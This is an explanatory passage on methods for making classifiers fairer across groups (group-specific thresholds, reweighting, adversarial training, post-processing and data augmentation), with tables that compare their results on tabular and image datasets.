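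Group-specific thresholds apply a different cutoff to each group's predictions without changing the network. In the earlier example, men's predictions ranged evenly from 30% to 90% and women's from 10% to 70%, so a single cutoff of 50% selected twice as large a share of men. With a cutoff of 60% for men and 40% for women, the employer would select half of each group. If unfair records had lowered every woman's prediction by 20 points, this would correct the error exactly. If the predictions were accurate, the employer would accept some women with a lower chance of success than some of the men it rejected. The employer also has to know each applicant's sex and use it openly, which the law may forbid.

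*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on tabular data about income, credit, reoffending, bank customers and healthcare, using four types of model, including a neural network. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, over 32 combinations of task and model. The adversarial method trains the model to make its predictions less dependent on the group. The adjusted decisions are meant to satisfy equalized odds.

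| Method | Selection rate, favoured group | Selection rate, other group | Qualified people selected, favoured group | Qualified people selected, other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −2.6 | +0.6 | −4.9 | +4.3 |
| Reweighting | −4.3 | +3.6 | −5.8 | +5.5 |
| Adjusting decisions after training | −2.4 | +4.4 | −4.3 | +2.5 |

On average, all three methods helped one group at the other's expense instead of making both worse off. Reweighting helped qualified people in the disadvantaged group slightly more than adversarial training did, without hiding anyone's group from the model.

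The results for images are less favourable. The next table compares several methods with well-tuned ordinary training on Tan and colleagues' test images. GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues used on the hair-colour photographs, concentrates on the group with the highest loss. OxonFair, which adjusts decisions after training, could not handle one of the seven datasets.

| Method | Both groups better | Only the worse-served group better | Both groups worse | Only the better-served group better |
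|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial removal (LAFTR) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GroupDRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Separate classifiers for each group | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Adjusting decisions (OxonFair) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Random changes to training images | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most successful method makes random changes to the training images to add variety, and was not designed for fairness. Tan and colleagues recommend trying it first and say it improves both fairness and accuracy. However, the performance gap between groups widened slightly in five of the seven datasets, because the better-served group gained more. The method suits a hospital that wants better diagnoses for everyone more than an employer that has to equalise selection rates.

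Petersen and colleagues recommend balancing the training data, collecting more examples from groups for which a model works badly, and checking those groups' labels for errors. These steps address problems that removing group information does not fix, such as a face recognition model having too few features to tell Ghanaian men apart.

Chen and colleagues also tried correcting only the decisions about the disadvantaged group. That group gained without any loss to the other, and the overall selection rate was only about one percentage point higher than when everyone's decisions were corrected. A lender that can approve a few more loans could use this approach, but an employer with a fixed number of jobs could not, because each additional woman it hired would take a place from someone else.
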